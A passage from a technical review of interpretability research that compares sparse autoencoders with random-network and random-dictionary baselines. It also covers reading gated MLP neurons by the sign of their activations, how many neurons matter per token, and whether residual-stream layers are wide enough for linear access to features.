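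The size of the problem depends on the network and the data. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored lower than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues could also tell a random one-layer model from a trained one. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier chess study in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way words are.

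### Dictionaries with random directions

Random baselines can also replace part of the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data built from 3,200 known features. These features had random directions in 100 neurons, and about 20 were active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct number of active latents.

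When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the feature directions. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while the plain TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When the features' frequencies varied as widely as they seem to in language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. They recovered mostly the most common features, as the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues would suggest.

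TopK's success with equal frequencies is surprising because the layer was so narrow. By the rule of thumb from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, sparse coding would need about 200 neurons to recover the values reliably, twice as many as the layer had. It may therefore be possible to learn a feature's direction from many inputs even when its value on a single input is hard to recover.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three handicapped SAEs:

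- one with random directions that never change
- one whose directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points
- one with fixed random encoder weights, which can learn only thresholds and directions

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The summary scores were close:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
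| Description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detection with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Selective change of one attribute | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A latent of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it. Training can point that component almost anywhere, so the latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with nearly any feature. The Gemma dictionary had 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, and the closest of that many random directions would typically reach only about 0.1. A good score for this baseline therefore means that moving from roughly the right direction to exactly the right one adds little to the test scores, not that random directions suffice.

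The SAE with completely fixed directions is a stricter control, but its encoder still learns when each latent should be active. Description and detection tests depend only on when latents are active, so a dictionary can score highly on them even if its directions mean nothing. The baseline with a fixed encoder learns the directions instead. All three baselines are partly trained, and each can do well on tests that depend mainly on the part that was trained.

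### What the tests still show after these controls

A high reconstruction or description score does not prove that an SAE has found the network's features, because both kinds of random baseline get similar scores. Still, a latent with an accurate description does follow the described pattern, which may be enough for someone who wants to search a collection of texts.

Detection scores need a baseline, like the one control tasks provide for probes. The useful number is the margin over a random network or a random dictionary, which was 0.03 in Korznikov and colleagues' results. The comparison with ordinary probes is less affected because it tested whether latents are useful, not whether they are real.

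Intervention results are harder to reproduce with random networks than with random dictionaries, since an untrained model has no sensible behaviour to change. Changing one attribute of a city while preserving the others worked as well with the constrained directions as with fully trained ones, possibly because an edit can combine many latents into a useful direction even when none of them is useful alone. The edit still shows that the combined direction affects the output. BeFOND outperformed one-pass SAEs on a similar test, but that result would be more informative with a baseline like the constrained directions.

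Even a single direction that reliably changes the output may not represent one concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Neither should happen if a direction represents one feature and its length represents that feature's intensity. Hewitt searched for vectors with this behaviour, so we can't infer how often the network's own directions behave this way. But a steering test at one strength supports a claim about that strength only. Testing the latent at several strengths and measuring its effect on unrelated tasks would make the claim stronger.

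### Reading neurons by sign and by output

In late 2026 several researchers questioned whether the neurons of MLP blocks need decomposing at all. Part of their case rests on a detail of modern neurons. The neurons in Bricken and colleagues' model used a ReLU, so they were never negative. Many current models compute each neuron's activation as a product:

a = SiLU(g) · u

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the block's input. SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The "gate" g therefore determines whether the neuron is active, and u can make the activation positive or negative. The neuron adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed output vector. A negative activation adds a multiple of −w, which can have a quite different effect on the model's output.

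Treating all the strong activations of such a neuron as one group may make it appear to respond to two unrelated subjects. Separating positive from negative activations gives two "poles", each with its own inputs and effect. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied an older model with weaker tools.

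Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on judgements about how weak an activation to count and what to regard as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A rater who saw only the end result might call the neuron polysemantic, although each step was a natural extension of the one before.

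If the two poles of a neuron represent different features, they form an antipodal pair like those in the 2022 toy model, so separate poles are compatible with superposition as Prieto and colleagues define it. Cammarata's evidence is a stronger challenge to the idea that networks arbitrarily mix unrelated features across many neurons, and that researchers must undo this mixing before they can study anything. According to Cammarata, the best-known example, a car feature that an image model seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons, was a misinterpretation, because no later neuron uses that combination.

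Shone and Dunlap look at what neurons add to the output instead of only what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" for two inputs with little in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the meaningful direction is −w, and a description based on what activates the neuron does not mention John. They also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

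Even without superposition, a neuron may respond to more than one feature. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on/off neuron and four equally likely features, exactly one of which is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts the next word perfectly when A is present and otherwise gives three words equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always gives two words equal probability, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, although no readout of it can distinguish A from B. Bricken and colleagues found mixed neurons when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time.

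### How many neurons matter at once

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or a single dominant one, but some were polysemantic.

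They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons by experimenting on them. A judge given the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what the neuron detects. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description. The simulated values repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement would have.

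The finding that few activations matter seems to depend on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the share was 12% when the neurons to keep were chosen from all active neurons, including those of an expert that is always on.

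These figures limit the usefulness of the claim that each neuron has a clear function, though they do not contradict it. An explanation with 286,000 readable parts per token is too long to read. Explaining a particular behaviour may take far fewer parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used them to trace which parts of a model cause an output.

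In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and steered models about as well as trained methods. However, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

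### Why the residual stream remains a separate problem

The neuron findings concern activations inside MLP blocks, but many SAEs for language models, including those of Korznikov and colleagues and Heap and colleagues, decompose the residual stream. Like a word embedding, the residual stream has no nonlinear function that would encourage features to line up with its coordinates.

Readable neurons can still crowd the residual stream. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own output vector, so a block's output has the form h = Wf, with neuron activations as the feature values. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions. If 286,000 neurons matter for a token, the average is about 4,600 per layer. For every pattern of 4,600 active neurons, with positive or negative activations, to produce a different output, a block's output would need at least 9,200 dimensions. Recovering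 the activations from even one block's output is therefore not guaranteed, and the residual stream also contains the outputs of all earlier blocks.

This would not matter to someone who can read the neurons directly, because they can trace an influence from a neuron in one block to a neuron in a later block without naming the features of the vector in between. But the later block receives only that vector, so what it can distinguish depends on the directions in the residual stream. It may also respond to combinations of neurons that no single neuron represents. The output vectors still provide candidate directions for a dictionary, and they have the advantage of coming from the model's own weights.

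### Do real layers lie where linear access fails?

The table applies the width formulas from earlier sections to published SAEs, treating each latent as a feature. "Linear access" is the formula behind Garg and colleagues' lower bound, with its unknown constant set to 1. "Separate cutoffs" is Li and colleagues' formula for random sets of on/off features, and "sparse coding" is the rule of thumb from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations. The Pythia dictionary comes from Heap and colleagues, and the other two come from Korznikov and colleagues.

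| Model | Width | Latents | Active latents | Linear access | Separate cutoffs | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 262,144 | 32 | 2,700 | 1,900 | 580 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 80 | 11,000 | 4,900 | 1,200 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 320 | 107,000 | 22,000 | 3,800 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 80 | 10,000 | 4,700 | 1,100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 320 | 97,000 | 21,000 | 3,500 |

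With 32 active latents, the layer is wide enough by every formula. With 80, Llama and Gemma fall in the range where sparse coding should work but linear access should not. With 320, Gemma's layer is too narrow even for sparse coding. Whether a layer is wide enough therefore depends mostly on the number of active latents, which researchers choose. Heap and colleagues fixed it at 32, while Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with targets from 80 to 320 on the same activations.

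The activations do not determine how many latents should be active. Allowing more active latents usually improves the reconstruction, with no obvious point at which every real feature is included and only noise remains. Feature absorption can make the count of active features too low, and tiling a curved feature can make it too high. The total number of features is just as uncertain but matters less, because the estimates depend on it only logarithmically. Raising it from 131,072 to a million, with 80 active, increases the linear-access figure by about a quarter.

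Like the earlier example with a million features, most of these cases lie outside the range of Garg and colleagues' bound for linear access. Their bound for on/off features and cutoffs does apply with 80 active features, but its constant is unknown. If the constant were a quarter, a width of 4,096 could be enough for Llama.

Borobia and colleagues avoid the unknown constant by calculating with actual directions. In every dictionary they examined, some feature had no working cutoff well before 80 features were active. If real layers have 80 active features and directions like these, linear access fails in the worst case, though it may never fail on real text. The directions also may not be the network's own.

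Linear probes work very well on language models, but people choose labels for properties that are common and easy to name, and a network is most likely to store those with little interference. Linear access would fail first for rare features in unusual combinations, and standard data sets contain few examples of either. A more direct test would repeat Barin-Pacela and colleagues' withheld-combination experiment on real text. If real layers are in the range where only nonlinear readouts work, linear probes should do worse than sparse coding on the withheld combinations, as long as the learned dictionary is accurate enough.
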